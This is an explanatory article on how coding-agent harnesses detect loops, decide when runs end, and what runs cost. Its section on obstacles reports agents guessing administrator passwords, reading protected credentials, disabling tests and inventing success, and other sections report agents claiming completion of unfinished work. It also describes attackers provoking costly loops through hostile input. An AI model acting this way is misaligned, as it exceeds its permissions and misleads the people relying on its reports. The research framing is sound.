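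It is better for the harness to provide a way to wait, such as a single command that returns only when the build is done, which would also save seven turns. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a separate command for repeated checks. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* gives the example of checking an automatic build every two minutes, up to 30 times. If the user sets no number, the harness pauses after 100 checks. OpenRouter lets developers exempt particular tools from its detector or specify which inputs it compares.

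Batch work can look like a loop too. According to *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026), Gemini CLI's loop-checking model was stopping agents doing legitimate work, such as adding a header to many files. It received only the most recent turns, not the user's request. Its vague instructions didn't tell it to compare the arguments of tool calls, so edits to ten different files looked like ten repeats.

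In March 2026 the developers gave the checking model the user's original request and told it that work across many files is not a loop and that rerunning a build is normal. They also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increased the usual gap between checks from 3 turns to 10. These changes make false alarms less likely, but a real loop can now run longer before the model checks for it.

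Tasks with unusual patterns cause particular trouble for loop detection. In a forum post titled *How to disable loop detection?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports asking its agent to play a puzzle game. Cursor ended the run with a message about "unrecoverable" looping, though such a game may well require pressing the same few keys many times.

Repetition alone is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents that investigate the causes of a problem. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agents repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Some of this repetition was probably a normal part of exploring. A detector that stopped every run with a repeated step would therefore have stopped most of the successful runs.

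### Stalls that detectors miss

An agent can stall without repeating itself. Suppose the sales script already prints the right averages, and the agent starts to improve the layout. It adds a line between the regions, widens a column, changes the line to a row of dots, then moves the heading. None of the five steps would catch this stall, because every edit has a new fingerprint, the file is different each time, and the script always finishes with exit code 0.

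The same problem can arise when a test fails. An agent that doesn't understand why a calculation is slightly off might change a constant from 0.1 to 0.11, then to 0.12, and so on. Its edits all differ, so the detector has to check whether the same test keeps failing. Comparing the full test output might not be enough, because the wrong number in the error message could change with each edit. Comparing only the names of the failing tests would work better here, although it could also flag an agent that is slowly approaching a fix.

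OpenRouter lists two similar gaps in its own detector, which looks for exact repeats. The detector misses repeated calls if the model includes the current time or a random value in each one, though a developer can fix this by telling it to ignore that input. It also misses a model that keeps making the same point in different words.

A language model that reads the record, as in Gemini CLI, could detect both the pointless layout changes and the drifting constant. But it must be given the user's goal, each check requires an extra model call, and it can miss a stall or flag a run that is making progress. The run still needs a cap for stalls that no detector catches.

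### Warnings, pauses and stops

After detecting a stall, the harness can warn the agent or pause it until someone responds. A false warning does little harm because the agent can carry on, but the agent may also ignore a correct one. Bui added the pause to OpenDev for this reason, since the agent can't continue once the harness stops running its commands. A pause is less useful when the agent works overnight and nobody is there to answer.

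Blocking the repeated command is less drastic than stopping the run, but it can create a new loop. OpenRouter warns that if a developer sets the detector to block calls but never stop the run, a model can keep retrying the blocked call. Each attempt still uses a turn. Only a separate limit on the whole run would end the loop, as with the reviewer that never approves the agent's work.

OpenRouter can also hand the next turn to a stronger model, then return to the cheaper one. This may help if the agent is stuck on one hard step. The developer can limit how often this happens in a conversation, which keeps the cost of the stronger model from building up as the loop repeats.

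The harness could instead restart the agent from the original task. This removes the repeated commands from the context, which are one likely cause of the repetition. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, restarting barely helped unless the new run could inspect the old code changes.

The thresholds in these systems seem to come from experience more than from experiments. Bui added a detector after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist, and Gemini CLI's developers raised their thresholds after false alarms. A team can test a threshold on records of its own past runs by counting the successful runs it would have stopped and the turns it would have saved on the failed ones.

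### Loops that an attacker provokes

So far the loops have been accidents, but somebody could also cause one on purpose. Agents read web pages, documents, bug reports and other text, some of which may come from an attacker. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can send an agent ordinary inputs but can't change its code or settings. Those inputs might affect what the model writes, which tools it calls or which errors it runs into, and so lead it to keep retrying, checking or handing work to other agents.

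The attacker pays for one request, and the agent's owner pays for every model call that follows. While the loop runs, the agent may also be unavailable to other users or repeat actions that affect things outside the program, such as opening a support ticket. Hou and colleagues worked from source code and did not attack any of the projects, so their 65 cases of possible runaway charges show where systems are exposed but do not measure how much an attack would cost.

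OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers attacks that run up the owner's bill and attacks that slow a service down or make it unavailable. It recommends limits on how much each user can request, time limits on long operations, and monitoring for unusual use.

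Most defences against accidental loops also work against deliberate ones. But an attacker can adapt, so a detector that looks for exact repeats offers little protection by itself. Hostile text may also influence a detector that uses a language model. When Gemini CLI's developers began passing the user's request to the checking model, an automatic code review flagged this as a security concern, and they added markers to separate the request from the model's instructions. Ordinary code can enforce a limit on turns, time or money regardless of what any text persuades a model to do.

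## How agents decide that they are finished

Caps and loop detectors end only some runs. The others end when the agent signals that it has finished, which it must decide without seeing the hidden tests. It can stop before the work is complete, keep working on code that is already correct, or keep attempting a task it can't solve. All three errors appeared in experiments from 2026, and a remedy for one can cause another.

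### Signals that end a run

Some harnesses require the agent to run an explicit command to signal that it is finished. In mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, the agent submits its work by running a command whose output starts with a set phrase. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the run then ends with the status "Submitted". If the run reaches a cost or step limit first, it ends with "LimitsExceeded". If a reply is badly formatted, the harness adds an error message to the context and continues the run. SWE-agent asks the agent to review its changes before accepting a submission.

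Other harnesses treat any reply without a command as the end of the run. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which pass. It then reports the fix in a text-only reply, which ends the run. GitHub's documentation for its command-line agent distinguishes between an event that means the loop has ended and one that means the model considers the task complete. The model can stop without sending the second event, and the harness makes no hidden calls to check the work.

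A reply without a command may mean that the agent has finished, or only that it is reporting progress. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task on which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped. The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, and the agent wrote no experiment code.

An explicit finish command avoids this problem, but some models often don't use it. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which had agents write whole software projects, GPT-5 did not call the finish tool in 84.5% of the 104 tasks, compared with 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

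A harness, instead of the agent, can also decide when to stop. It might end the run once the self-tests have passed a set number of times, or when a separate program predicts that the run will fail.

### Stopping before the work is done

*PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. The researchers read some of the records and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that it had completed the replication or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve.

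The researchers then built a second agent that had no way to end its run, with prompts that encouraged it to work in small steps. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Free to finish | Made to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

The prompts also changed, so the gains may not come only from the extra work. The researchers suspect the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better than Claude. Extra time by itself added little, as o1 scored 26.0% with 36 hours.

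Those models are old, but current ones also stop early. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 long programming tasks. Each task was a chain of 5 to 15 large requests about the same code, such as updating an interpreter to the next version of its language. The agent had two to four hours for each request.

Only 12% of the failed requests ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed request left 77 to 93 minutes unused. The researchers classified a sample of the agents' closing reports on failed requests:

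| What the agent reported | Share of failed requests |
|---|---|
| The work was complete, with no known problem | 52% |
| Specific checks failed or features were missing | 26% |
| Time was running out | 3% |
| No closing report | 19% |

The 26% are the clearest cases of stopping too early, because the agents had identified unfinished work and had a median of 66 minutes left. In the 52%, the agent usually had no test result showing that work remained, so these look more like false passes. Extra time might not have helped in these cases. When the same model passed a request in one run and failed it in another, the two runs lasted about equally long.

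Some models' reports of completion are more reliable than others'. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported that a request was complete and named no problem, its work still failed the hidden tests 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its requests. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost no help in judging whether the work would pass.

Successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in what the agents checked their work against. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built an independent set of conformance tests in a successful run and fixed the bugs they exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against one existing TLS program.

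Agents stop early outside programming too. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called the finish tool with required work still unfinished. The researchers think this happened mainly because the agents didn't find a way to reach the required outcome. In that case, forcing them to continue would help only if they then found one.

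### Continuing after the code is correct

On smaller tasks, however, agents often keep working after their code is already correct. For *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later tested each distinct version with the benchmark's hidden tests. If the code first passes at step 30 and the run ends at step 50, the agent has spent 20 steps, or 40% of the run, on a task it had already solved.

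The medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | First correct version | Steps after it | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Step 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Step 38 | 57 | 60% |

Agents spent about half to two-thirds of these later steps running tests or other checks, and most of the rest reading files. Some checking is necessary, but agents sometimes broke correct code during the extra steps. They ended up submitting wrong code in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct version, depending on the model and benchmark.

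### Replaying runs to test a stopping rule

A stopping rule ends a run based on what has happened so far. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on about 6,000 runs by eight open models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and most experiments used Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent or SWE-agent.

The researchers turned each run into a record of its code and cost:

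1. They restored the project to its original state and executed the agent's recorded commands again, without calling the model.
2. After each command, they saved the agent's changes to the code so far, known as a patch. (In newer runs they saved the patches while the agent worked.)
3. They ran the hidden tests on every distinct patch.
4. They calculated what the model calls had cost up to that command.

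An invented example shows what such a record contains:

| Command | What the agent does | Patch | Hidden tests | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Edits a function | A | Pass | $0.10 |
| 22 | Runs its tests, which pass | A | Pass | $0.11 |
| 30 | Runs them again, and they pass | A | Pass | $0.16 |
| 38 | Rewrites part of the function | B | Fail | $0.21 |
| 40 | Submits | B | Fail | $0.22 |

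If the agent stopped at the first passing self-test, it would submit patch A at a cost of $0.11. If it waited for the same patch to pass twice, it would submit it at $0.16. Without a stopping rule, the agent spends $0.22 and submits a wrong patch.

This works because a rule that only ends a run can't affect the steps before it. It doesn't work for a new prompt or a retrained model, which would change those steps too.

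Comparing a stopping rule with the full version of the same runs also removes much of the chance variation. For one set of runs, the researchers calculated that 56 tasks would be enough to detect a two-point change in the resolve rate. Separate runs would require about 1,200 tasks, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

Replaying produced the recorded final patch in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. This is good evidence that the method works, although it doesn't confirm every intermediate patch.

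In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. The model then ran 18 more commands on average, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it submitted the patch it already had when the test passed. In SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 90% of runs, and the model then ran 44 to 51 more commands, which accounted for 66% of the cost.

### Stopping after two passes

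The simplest rule, stopping at the first passing self-test, cut mini-SWE-agent's costs by 24% to 31% but lowered its resolve rate by up to 3.9 points on new tasks. A passing self-test was weak evidence that the task was solved, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test passed.

Yang and colleagues' main rule waits for a second pass on an unchanged patch before stopping the agent. On 386 new runs, it cut costs by 22.8% and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided before these runs to call quality preserved only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than two points. The interval did not rule this out, so the true loss may be larger than two points.

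An earlier version of the analysis had passed this test and found no loss, but its scoring had missed changes that agents had "staged" (marked for saving) in the version-control program Git. Correcting this moved the estimate from zero to −1.0, so differences of about a point in these experiments are fragile.

The rule is worthwhile only if it saves more than the lost solved tasks are worth. If 1,000 runs cost $1 each, it would save about $228 and lose about 10 solved tasks, so a solved task would have to be worth less than about $23.

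### Why the same rule is safe for one agent and harmful for another

Stopping early changes the result only if the agent would have gone on to change its code, and only if that change would have mattered. Yang and colleagues express this as:

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

ΔQ is the change in the resolve rate. The other terms are:

- **r** is the share of runs that the rule stops.
- **u** is the share of those stopped runs in which the final patch would have been different.
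- **δ** (delta) is the net repair per change. Among the runs counted in u, it is the share in which later work would have fixed wrong code, minus the share in which it would have broken correct code.

Suppose a rule stops 80 of 100 runs early, so r is 0.8. In 20 of those 80, the agent would have changed its patch, so u is 0.25. Those changes would have fixed five wrong patches, broken one correct patch and made no difference to the other 14, so δ is (5 − 1) / 20 = 0.2. Stopping early therefore changes the share of tasks solved by −0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.04, or four fewer tasks in 100. If the changes would instead have fixed one patch and broken five, δ would be −0.2 and stopping early would solve four more tasks.

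With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the rule of waiting for two passes before stopping ended 88% of runs. If those runs had continued, the agent would have changed its patch in 40% of them, with a net repair of 0.08. The estimated loss is therefore 2.8 percentage points (0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08), in return for a saving of 54%.

In mini-SWE-agent, the same model's changes were worth about as much, with a net repair of 0.07. But it would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. Even if the rule had stopped every run, the loss would have been only 0.7 points, and the measured loss was 0.3. (This figure covers all the runs, including those used to design the rule, while the loss of 1.0 point comes from the 386 new ones.)

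The harness therefore accounted for most of the difference. In SWE-agent the model took nearly twice as many steps and ran the project's tests 12 to 16 times per run, compared with 4 to 9. Some of that work improved the patches. Between the first passing self-test and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became correct and only three correct ones became wrong.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, δ was −0.18. The agent's later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so the rule raised the resolve rate by 0.9 points and cut the cost by 13.5%.

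The rule rarely applied to Qwen3-Coder, two Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash. A recognised test passed in at most 6% of their runs, partly because some of these models checked their code with their own scripts. Counting those scripts as tests lowered Qwen3.6-27B's resolve rate by 5.7 to 8.7 points, which suggests that a script running without an error is weaker evidence than a pass on the project's own tests.

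A team can measure r and u from its ordinary records, but measuring δ requires hidden tests. The researchers tried using δ from other models to predict the loss for a new one. The predictions weren't clearly better than those of a simpler method, and they failed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its δ has the opposite sign.

### What perfect hindsight would save

Yang and colleagues calculated the most that early stopping could save by applying a hypothetical rule that used the hidden-test results for each recorded run. When restricted to stopping at passing self-tests, this rule would cut Qwen3.6-27B's cost by 25% in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent without losing any solved tasks. The real rule, which waits for two passes, achieved 68% to 77% of the possible saving for three models in mini-SWE-agent. In SWE-agent it achieved 95%, but its resolve rate was 4.4 points lower than the hypothetical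 rule's.

If the imaginary rule could stop after any command, it would save 73% to 90%. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75%. Of this, 39 percentage points come from stopping successful runs as soon as their code is correct, and 36 come from abandoning, after one command, the 30% of runs that never succeed.

No real rule can stop an agent exactly when its code becomes correct, because the rule would need the hidden-test results while the agent is still working. Code often becomes correct before any self-test has passed, when nothing in the run's record yet shows that it is right. Runs that will fail are also hard to recognise early, as Srinivasan and colleagues found.

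### Asking or training the agent to stop

The agent's own judgement wasn't a good substitute for a stopping rule. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3.6-27B to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4%. When they asked it at its first passing self-test whether to submit, it agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to carry on, the code it already had was correct 61% to 72% of the time, judged by the hidden tests.

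A separate copy of the model, given only the bug report, the patch and the test output, was also too cautious. It marked 160 of 272 correct patches as needing more work.

Training the model to stop worked better. The researchers cut off the model's own runs where the same patch had passed twice, and trained the model to submit at that point. Over six repetitions of the training, the model saved an average of 30% and lost 1.2 points on tasks it hadn't trained on, though the results again couldn't rule out a larger loss. When the training examples stopped at random points instead, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of its tasks.

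All eight models were open, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna show that commercial models also keep working after they have solved a task, but nobody has shown that the two-pass rule suits them.

### Using experience from earlier tasks

A stopping rule can also draw on similar past tasks. In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a library of short summaries of an agent's successful repairs on 207 other tasks. Each summary describes the problem, the main steps of the repair and the reasons for trusting it. For a new task, the harness finds the most similar summary and adds it to the context. After each edit and each test run, the agent rates its confidence that the code is sufficient, and the run ends if the rating is above a threshold.

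The researchers also applied the method to Trae Agent, which writes several patches for each task and then selects one. After each patch, the model rates how likely it is to succeed. The agent stops writing patches if the rating is high, because no more are needed, or if it is very low, because the agent probably can't solve the task.

EET cut the total cost of running Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini on SWE-bench Verified from $161.79 to $116.18, and the agent still resolved 66.2% of the tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, EET lowered the cost from $170.01 to $107.56 and the resolve rate from 70.2% to 70.0%. The savings were smaller for mini-SWE-agent, at about 19%, because it writes only one patch per task.

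Guo and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn, using Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini. Stopping early without the summaries cut the cost by 58.9% but lowered the resolve rate by 10.4 points. Using the summaries without early stopping raised the cost by 3.1%. So the savings came from early stopping, and the summaries helped the agent avoid stopping at the wrong time. Without the summaries, the agent was too confident, while Qwen3.6-27B in Yang and colleagues' experiment was too cautious. A model's confidence may need raising or lowering before a harness can use it.

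The method depends on having relevant past repairs. On 50 tasks from projects that weren't in the library, it cut the cost from $12.70 to $9.60 and left the resolve rate unchanged at 14%. But that is only seven solved tasks, so the test could easily have missed a drop in the resolve rate.

### Failing to give up

An agent cannot complete some tasks until somebody else removes an obstacle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, created such obstacles in 102 repair tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only. An agent had enough evidence that it needed outside help once it had tried to edit a file, seen that the administrator owned it and failed to change its permissions.

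Across the eight models in the study, agents collected such evidence in 98.6% of runs with a lasting obstacle, after about 7.5 steps on average. They could have ended the run at that point and marked the work as unverified. Most continued. The researchers then repeated the runs with an extra tool that let the agent hand the task to a person, along with instructions for using it:

| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
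|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used the whole 80-step budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. All the unsafe requests that the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Agents that can't succeed may also invent a success. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), this happened in 26% of failed runs and began when the agent could no longer recover.

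The tool's effect varied widely between models. The share of Kimi K2.5's runs that used the whole budget fell by 73 percentage points, but Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 19.7% of its runs. For that model, the researchers added a monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence and suggested reviewing what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs in which the model asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the obstacle, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

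Making it easier to give up also led some agents to do so too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over the task without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

A request for help also has to give the person who receives it enough information to act on, and a language model judged that 74.1% of the requests did. Nearly all of them described the obstacle, but about a third left out some of what the agent had already done or tested.

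### Predicting that a run will fail

Most failing runs don't contain such clear evidence. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small language models on finished runs to estimate the risk that a run will fail. The monitor reads the last three commands and their output at step 5 and every third step after that. It ends the run if the estimated risk is too high.

A monitor has to save more than it costs. Let g be the share of the original cost that it saves by ending runs, m the cost of the monitoring as a share of the same total, and f the share of successful runs that it ends by mistake. The cost becomes 1 − g + m of the original and the number of solved tasks becomes 1 − f, so the cost per solved task falls only if:

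g > m + f

Using a large model to monitor an agent often costs more than it saves. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, stopping runs early saved 16.0% of the cost, but the monitoring added 44.9%. The monitor also stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Overall, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

StopLoss is much cheaper, at about $0.00024 per check. With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes, but it caught only 5% of the failures.

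On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold cut the cost per solved task by 24.2%, but the monitor also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Cost per solved task can therefore be a misleading target, because it leaves out the value of the tasks lost when the monitor stops a run. A team that needs those 40 tasks solved has to pay for new runs or do the work itself.

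## What a run costs and why the cost varies

Stopping an agent halfway through a run tends to save more than half the cost, because the record the harness sends to the model grows with every turn. For the same reason, a run that takes twice as many turns as expected can more than double the bill.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, give a formula for how much text the model reads at turn t:

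Cₜ = C₀ + (o₁ + r₁) + (o₂ + r₂) + … + (oₜ₋₁ + rₜ₋₁)

- **Cₜ** is the number of tokens in the context at turn t.
- **C₀** is the starting text: the harness's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the task.
- **o** is what the model wrote in an earlier turn, and **r** is the output that came back from its command.

Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first turn, 10,500 at the second and 29,500 at the fortieth. Over the whole run, it reads:

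| | 40 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text, sent again each turn | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Text added during the run | 390,000 | 1,580,000 |
| Total input tokens | 790,000 | 2,380,000 |

Doubling the number of turns triples the amount of text the model reads. The first row doubles, but the second roughly quadruples, because more turns add more text and the model rereads it more often.

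The starting text can be large too. GitHub points out that a set of 40 tools can add 10 to 15 kilobytes of descriptions to every turn, even if the agent uses only two of them.

### What prompt caching changes

Providers don't charge the full price for all this rereading. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the results of processing a text and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. An agent's record normally only gets longer, so almost all of it qualifies. Kumar and Pandey therefore calculate the cost of a run by adding up this amount for every turn:

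cached price × hₜ + input price × (Cₜ − hₜ) + output price × oₜ

Here hₜ is the number of tokens that come from the cache, and Cₜ − hₜ is the number that are new.

Suppose that, in the example, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price and everything a turn adds counts as new at the next turn. The 40-turn run then has 29,500 new tokens and 760,500 cached ones. Excluding output, it costs as much as 29,500 + 76,050 = 105,550 tokens at full price, and the 80-turn run costs as much as 49,500 + 233,050 = 282,550. Caching removes almost nine-tenths of the input cost, but the longer run still costs 2.7 times as much as the shorter one.

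Text also costs more the earlier it enters the record. If a command prints a 5,000-token log at turn 10 of the 80-turn run, the model reads it 70 times, once at full price and 69 times at a tenth of that price. This costs as much as 39,500 full-price tokens. The same log printed at turn 70 costs as much as 9,500.

Kumar and Pandey estimated that 98.6% of input tokens in 600 published runs would come from the cache. Ignoring the discount for cached tokens would overstate the cost of those runs about sevenfold. Both figures assume nearly perfect caching, but providers delete cached text after a while or send a request to a machine that doesn't have it. At half the ideal caching efficiency, ignoring the discount would overstate the cost 1.45-fold.

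Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a run can raise the cost, because the new model has no cache of the record. Suppose the main model costs $3.00 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, and a second model costs $0.60 per million new ones. Reading the whole record with the second model would cost $0.60 per million tokens, twice the main model's cached price, even though the second model's price for new input is 80% lower.

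Which tokens make up most of the bill depends on the model and its prices. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that cached input was the largest cost at every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, although each output token costs many times as much as a cached input token. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51% of its cost.

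### Turns and the size of tool output

Many tools that promise cheaper agents shorten command output. To see how much this could reduce costs, Kumar and Pandey compared their 600 runs by number of turns and average size of tool output. The runs came from two open models, each in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent.

Turn count alone explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and average output size explained 4%. (Logarithms compare runs by ratio, so $2 is as far from $1 as $1 is from 50 cents.) Cost rose with turn count to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. The tenth of runs with the fewest turns had a median of 36 turns, and the tenth with the most had a median of 168. The longest runs cost seven times as much as the shortest, even though their commands returned less text.

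These associations don't show that removing turns would save that much or leave the success rate unchanged. Some link between turns and cost is inevitable because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Part of the pattern may come from differences between agents, since the combination with the longest runs had the smallest outputs. The dataset excluded runs that reached the turn limit, so a run in which an agent kept rereading a huge log until the harness stopped it would be missing.

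Tool output accounts for only 4% of the variance but a much larger share of the bill. It made up 66% to 74% of the text added during these runs. If a harness could shrink all of it to a twentieth of its size, for free and without losing anything useful, costs would fall by 48% to 60%.

Real methods save less. Half of all outputs were shorter than about 300 tokens, so there is little to cut from most of them. The largest share of the text came from edits, when the tool shows the agent the code it has just changed, which the agent is likely to need. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a compressor whose early versions removed too much, so agents repeated work or opened the full saved output. This raised total cost and lowered the success rate.

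### How much the same task can vary

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each, using OpenHands. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. But on average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal ran Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark, 15 times in each setup, and reports a 1.34-fold spread.

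These three figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 30-fold | The most extreme difference between runs on one task |
| 2-fold | The most expensive of four runs with the cheapest, on average |
| 1.34-fold | A single run with the typical cost, over 15 repeats |

The last figure is a geometric standard deviation, so if costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. The highest and lowest of four random draws from a bell curve are about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. The most expensive of four of Smékal's runs would therefore cost about 1.8 times as much as the least expensive (1.34 to the power of 2.06), which is close to the twofold difference Bai and colleagues found.

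Chance variation of that size would almost never produce a 30-fold difference, even across thousands of comparisons. A more likely cause is that one run ended almost immediately or another got badly stuck. This was less likely on Smékal's tasks, because Kimi K3 solved four of the five at least 98% of the time. The models failed many of Bai and colleagues' tasks, and the most expensive tasks also varied the most between runs.

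A single run will therefore usually cost within about a third of the usual amount, with a small risk of a far larger bill. Over hundreds of runs, the ordinary variation mostly averages out, but a few stuck runs can still add noticeably to the total.

### Whether expensive runs do better

More expensive runs aren't reliably more accurate. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off, and was highest at a middling cost. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again far more often.

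A large bill is therefore no evidence of careful work. But high spending may not cause the failures, since an agent that has misunderstood a bug will probably both spend more and fail more often.

The models also used more tokens on tasks they couldn't solve. All eight solved 230 of the tasks, and none solved another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens per task on those 100 than on the 230, but Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues think that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task, which fits the experiments in which agents kept working after meeting a lasting obstacle.

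Some models use more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the tasks that every model solved. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more overall if it needs many more tokens to do the same job.

### Estimating the cost in advance

The agents were poor at predicting the cost of a run before starting it. Bai and colleagues let each agent look around the project and then estimate how many tokens the repair would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Every model tended to underestimate.

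Making the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

Human judgements of difficulty are only a rough guide to token use. Tasks that the benchmark's reviewers rated as longer tended to use more tokens, but about 7% of those rated at under 15 minutes used more than the average task rated at over an hour.

Running a task once predicts its cost better than relying on data from other tasks. Smékal used one run at a low reasoning setting, which cost 11 cents, to predict the task's average cost with other settings and differently worded requests. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% for a prediction based only on other tasks. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.72. To cover the true average cost in 90% of cases, a user would have to set aside 1.9 times the predicted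 amount.

This is useful for recurring work, such as a weekly update to the same report. It is of little use to someone fixing a single bug, because the trial run is itself an attempt at the repair and would usually succeed on tasks as easy as Smékal's.

### How the request and the harness affect the cost

The way a user describes a task can change its cost. Smékal wrote a detailed specification for each of five tasks, with requirements and examples of correct behaviour, and then removed parts of it. Reducing the specification to a short statement of what the user needed raised the cost by 29.7% on average, but the increase ranged from 13% to 115% across the tasks, so the average is uncertain. The shorter description had no clear effect on the share of runs that succeeded.

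Longer descriptions weren't always better. Removing the list of assumptions or the success criteria made no measurable difference. At the low reasoning setting, the cheapest request on four of the five tasks contained only the output of the failing tests. Concrete examples of what has to work seem to help the agent more than general statements. None of the requests made the cost more consistent from run to run.

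Asking an agent to be thorough can be expensive. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested different instructions on 24 coding tasks. Six open models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning when told to develop several approaches, compare them and use the best. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% without the instruction.

Runs in which the agent kept rechecking facts it had already settled cost 18 times as much as runs without such checks, and were no more successful. Some of that difference may come from the harness. On the same tasks with the same models, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as a smaller harness called PI.DEV. Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much starting text and took 2 to 7 times as many turns. About half of its commands ran tests.

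These tasks were easy enough that agents nearly always succeeded, so extra checking had little chance to improve the results. Telling agents to do less, by making the smallest sufficient change and then stopping, did no harm on clearly described tasks. On an ambiguous one, agents with that instruction failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't read a file of requirements in the project. Without the instruction, none of the five runs failed.

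### TokenEconomizer

An agent usually starts each task without knowing what it learned on the last one. Microsoft Research's *TokenEconomizer* (2026) introduces an open-source plugin that uses an agent's earlier work on a project to make later tasks cheaper. In the accompanying paper, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) first examined spending on 60 SWE-bench tasks from six projects. The 10 failed tasks (17%) accounted for 32% of the spending.

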